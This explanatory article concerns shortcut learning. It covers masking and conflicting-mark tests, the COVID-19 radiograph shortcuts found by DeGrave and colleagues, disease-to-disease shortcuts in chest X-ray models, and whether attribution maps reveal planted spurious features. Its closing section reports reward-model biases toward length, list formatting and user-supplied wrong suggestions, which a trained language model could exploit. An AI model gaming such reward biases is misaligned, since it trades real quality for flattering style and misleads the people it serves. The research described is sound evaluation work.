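Even a crude mask can be informative, because a network that still performs well with the diseased region covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* compared AUCs under different masks and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The second result is only weak evidence that the glaucoma networks use no shortcuts, because a shortcut can lie in the same region as the disease, where a mask removes both.

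### When the mark and the disease disagree

A tester can use a set of conflicting images to measure how much the classifier's performance depends on the shortcut. The tester can give every image the mark of a randomly chosen healthy image, so that the marks carry no information, or reverse the marks' link to the disease by swapping the marks of diseased and healthy images.

| Classifier | Mark as in training | Mark uninformative | Mark reversed |
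|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for all three measurements | 0.952 | 0.798 | 0.500 |
| The same, with half the weight on the mark | 0.943 | 0.854 | 0.701 |
| Spot and exposure | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Mark only | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |

The AUCs in the first row follow from the score's two parts. On the training data, the corrected spot brightness and the mark each move the class means of the score 25/9 apart, and the variance within each class is 50/9. Taking all the marks from healthy images removes one of these contributions but leaves the variance unchanged, so d falls from 2.36 to 1.18. The optimal classifier then does worse than the one that never used the mark. Reversing the link makes the two contributions cancel, which gives an AUC of 0.500 even though the classifier has learned something about the lesion. This is a reason to run both tests.

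In the second row, halving the weight on the mark lowers AUC by 0.009 on the original test images but raises it by 0.201 on the reversed ones. The original test data therefore give little indication of how much the classifier relies on the mark.

A tester may be able to use real images instead of edited ones, which avoids the problem of unrealistic edits. In the example, about 20% of the diseased images have a mark weaker than the midpoint between the two class averages, and the hospital could collect these along with healthy images that have strong marks. This doesn't work when the shortcut separates the classes perfectly, because then no image has a mark that conflicts with its class.

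The AUC should not be the only measure. If the marks of all patients at a new hospital follow the distribution of the healthy images, the AUC is again 0.798, but at the old threshold of even odds the true positive rate falls from 88% to 50%, while the false positive rate stays at 12%. If all the marks follow the distribution of the diseased images, the true positive rate stays at 88%, but the false positive rate rises from 12% to 50%.

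### Data from another hospital

Images from another source test many possible shortcuts at once, including some that nobody has thought of. But a fall in performance is hard to interpret. If the second hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease, when the difference in brightness between their spots and healthy ones is half as large, the AUC of the classifier that uses only spot and exposure falls from 0.881 to 0.722, even though it uses no shortcut. Stable performance can mislead too. If the second hospital also sends its sick patients to a machine that leaves a strong mark, the optimal classifier, which uses this mark, keeps its AUC of 0.952.

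Both difficulties arose in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

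They rebuilt a typical network of this kind. Its positives came from a repository of 408 radiographs, most cropped from scientific publications, and its negatives from 112,120 radiographs taken at one American institution. On images from the Valencia region of Spain, the network's predictive performance fell by half. A network trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though its positives and negatives came from the same region.

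DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed it too. The original network still showed it when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to be the cause.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the score. The maps often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show the patient's left or right side, so the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying its odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the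 shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

These edits are convincing evidence that the network responds to markers and posture, but they involve too few images to show how much of its performance depends on those features. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance comes from detecting the disease. Half of it disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest, though they do not quantify how much, probably came from shortcuts that also work there, since patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in both collections.

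Checking the data can suggest what to edit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether classifiers that respond only to a particular image property could separate the two classes. Sharpness and contrast separated them in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Current chest X-ray models

Modern chest X-ray models look for many conditions at once, so another possible shortcut is to use one disease as evidence for another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested this with an image generator that redraws a real X-ray and adds a condition named in a text prompt. Two radiologists assessed 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% to be realistic, and for the six conditions the study kept, the requested one was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers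 dropped two others, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because the tool often failed to add them.

They then added one condition at a time to X-rays without any findings and gave the edited images to four existing models. In every model, adding one condition changed the predicted probabilities of all the others. Ark+, a foundation model trained on several large collections, responded least. Even so, adding a lung mass raised its predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

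Some of these changes are correct, because the tool often added conditions that the researchers had not requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images when they asked for edema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35% to 50% when they asked for other conditions. A model that then predicts an enlarged heart may be right. The evidence of error is stronger for conditions that the tool rarely added by accident, such as hernia. Because the comparison is between redrawn images and originals, a model could also be responding to traces of the generator. Either accidental additions or these traces could explain why both foundation models tended to find edema whatever the researchers had added. Testing the models on images redrawn without a new condition would help to separate the two explanations.

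Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real and edited images together. On a Spanish collection not used in training, its AUC for hernia was 0.898, compared with 0.784 for a similar model trained only on real images, while its AUC for lung masses was slightly lower. But the edits added only one condition at a time, and the new model learned a shortcut in the opposite direction, underestimating a condition when another was present.

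### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Editing an input tests a feature that someone has already identified. Explanations such as saliency maps might help identify these features, as they did with the laterality markers, although DeGrave and colleagues already suspected the dataset. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion.

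In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, researchers planted a shortcut in one class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether each network had learned to rely on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

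When the tester knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, attribution maps usually highlighted it. In hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those networks did not use it. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

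If the tester does not know about the tag, she may look only at images without it. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps that networks with and without the shortcut gave for such hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. By the researchers' rule of thumb, this similarity is weak, so the maps did differ, but someone with a single network has no normal one to compare it with.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned a randomly chosen half of the participants about the possible shortcuts. Participants saw explanations in the form of attribution maps, scores for the influence of named concepts, or the training images that had most affected a decision, except for a control group, which saw only predictions.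 The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that was both warned and shown concept scores rejected the network that used the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective for unknown shortcuts. The ratings in the table also allow a milder reading, because unwarned people who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated the shortcut network one point below the normal one. They may have noticed something odd without being sure enough to reject it. But a one-point difference is weak evidence either way, since the warned control group rated the shortcut network above the normal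 one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanations do this. A good score would show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a test with people would be needed to show whether they would notice it.

### Length and style in reward models

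Language models provide a case in which the shortcut comes from the labels. A reward model is a network that scores answers written by a language model, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a label for the answer that a person preferred, so it is a classifier of pairs. If R₁ and R₂ are its scores for the two answers, the usual Bradley-Terry model gives

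P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

When preferences have this form, cross-entropy is lowest if R₁ − R₂ equals the log-odds that people choose answer 1. The optimal reward model therefore reproduces whatever preferences the labels contain. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers more than half the time, the optimal model scores the longer one higher, and a model without that preference predicts the labels less well.

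Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If the answers differed in nothing else, the optimal bonus for a list would be log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. But the lists may also have had better content. A reward model that could judge content perfectly would then need a smaller bonus, while one that cannot tell whether an answer is correct would use the format as a clue. Length can also be a clue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answers.

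Separating style from content requires controlled edits. For each of five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, making them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each pair. The models tested in the study chose the more list-like answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%.

An optimal reward model could prefer the list in 89.5% of pairs even though the labels favor lists only 65.5% of the time. If every list had a 65.5% chance of being chosen, the optimal model would score the list higher every time. Comparing the model with people on the same edited pairs is more informative. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in only about 15% of pairs, so they had largely learned what people like. For technical language and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half, which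 is worse than guessing, so those preferences are hard to defend as a faithful copy of human taste.

Rewriting text has the side effects described above for images. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed the corresponding remedy in *RATE*, and Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted it. *RATE* demonstrates the remedy on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero. Applied to real reward models, the method found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison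 of long and short answers did.

Another choice is which answer to edit. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a plainer style, keeps the question and the rejected answer fixed, and records how much the difference in reward changes and whether the preference flips. A pair with no valid rewrite gets a sensitivity of zero, so a zero can mean that the pair was never tested. *BiasReducer* (2026) also uses conflicting inputs, from a benchmark in which the better answer always has the less elaborate style.

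In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) held correctness fixed while changing length. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a wordier version of the correct one, about 480 words. A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. None of the five models they tested did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually chose the correct answer when it was the long one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection. Mistakes introduced when the correct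 answers were lengthened could also contribute.

Other edits exposed larger problems. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model had answered correctly. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

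All these tests started from a feature the researchers had chosen. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for candidate features. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and keeps those that pass a test with edited answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six possible biases in one reward model, which its developers then used to write new training examples.
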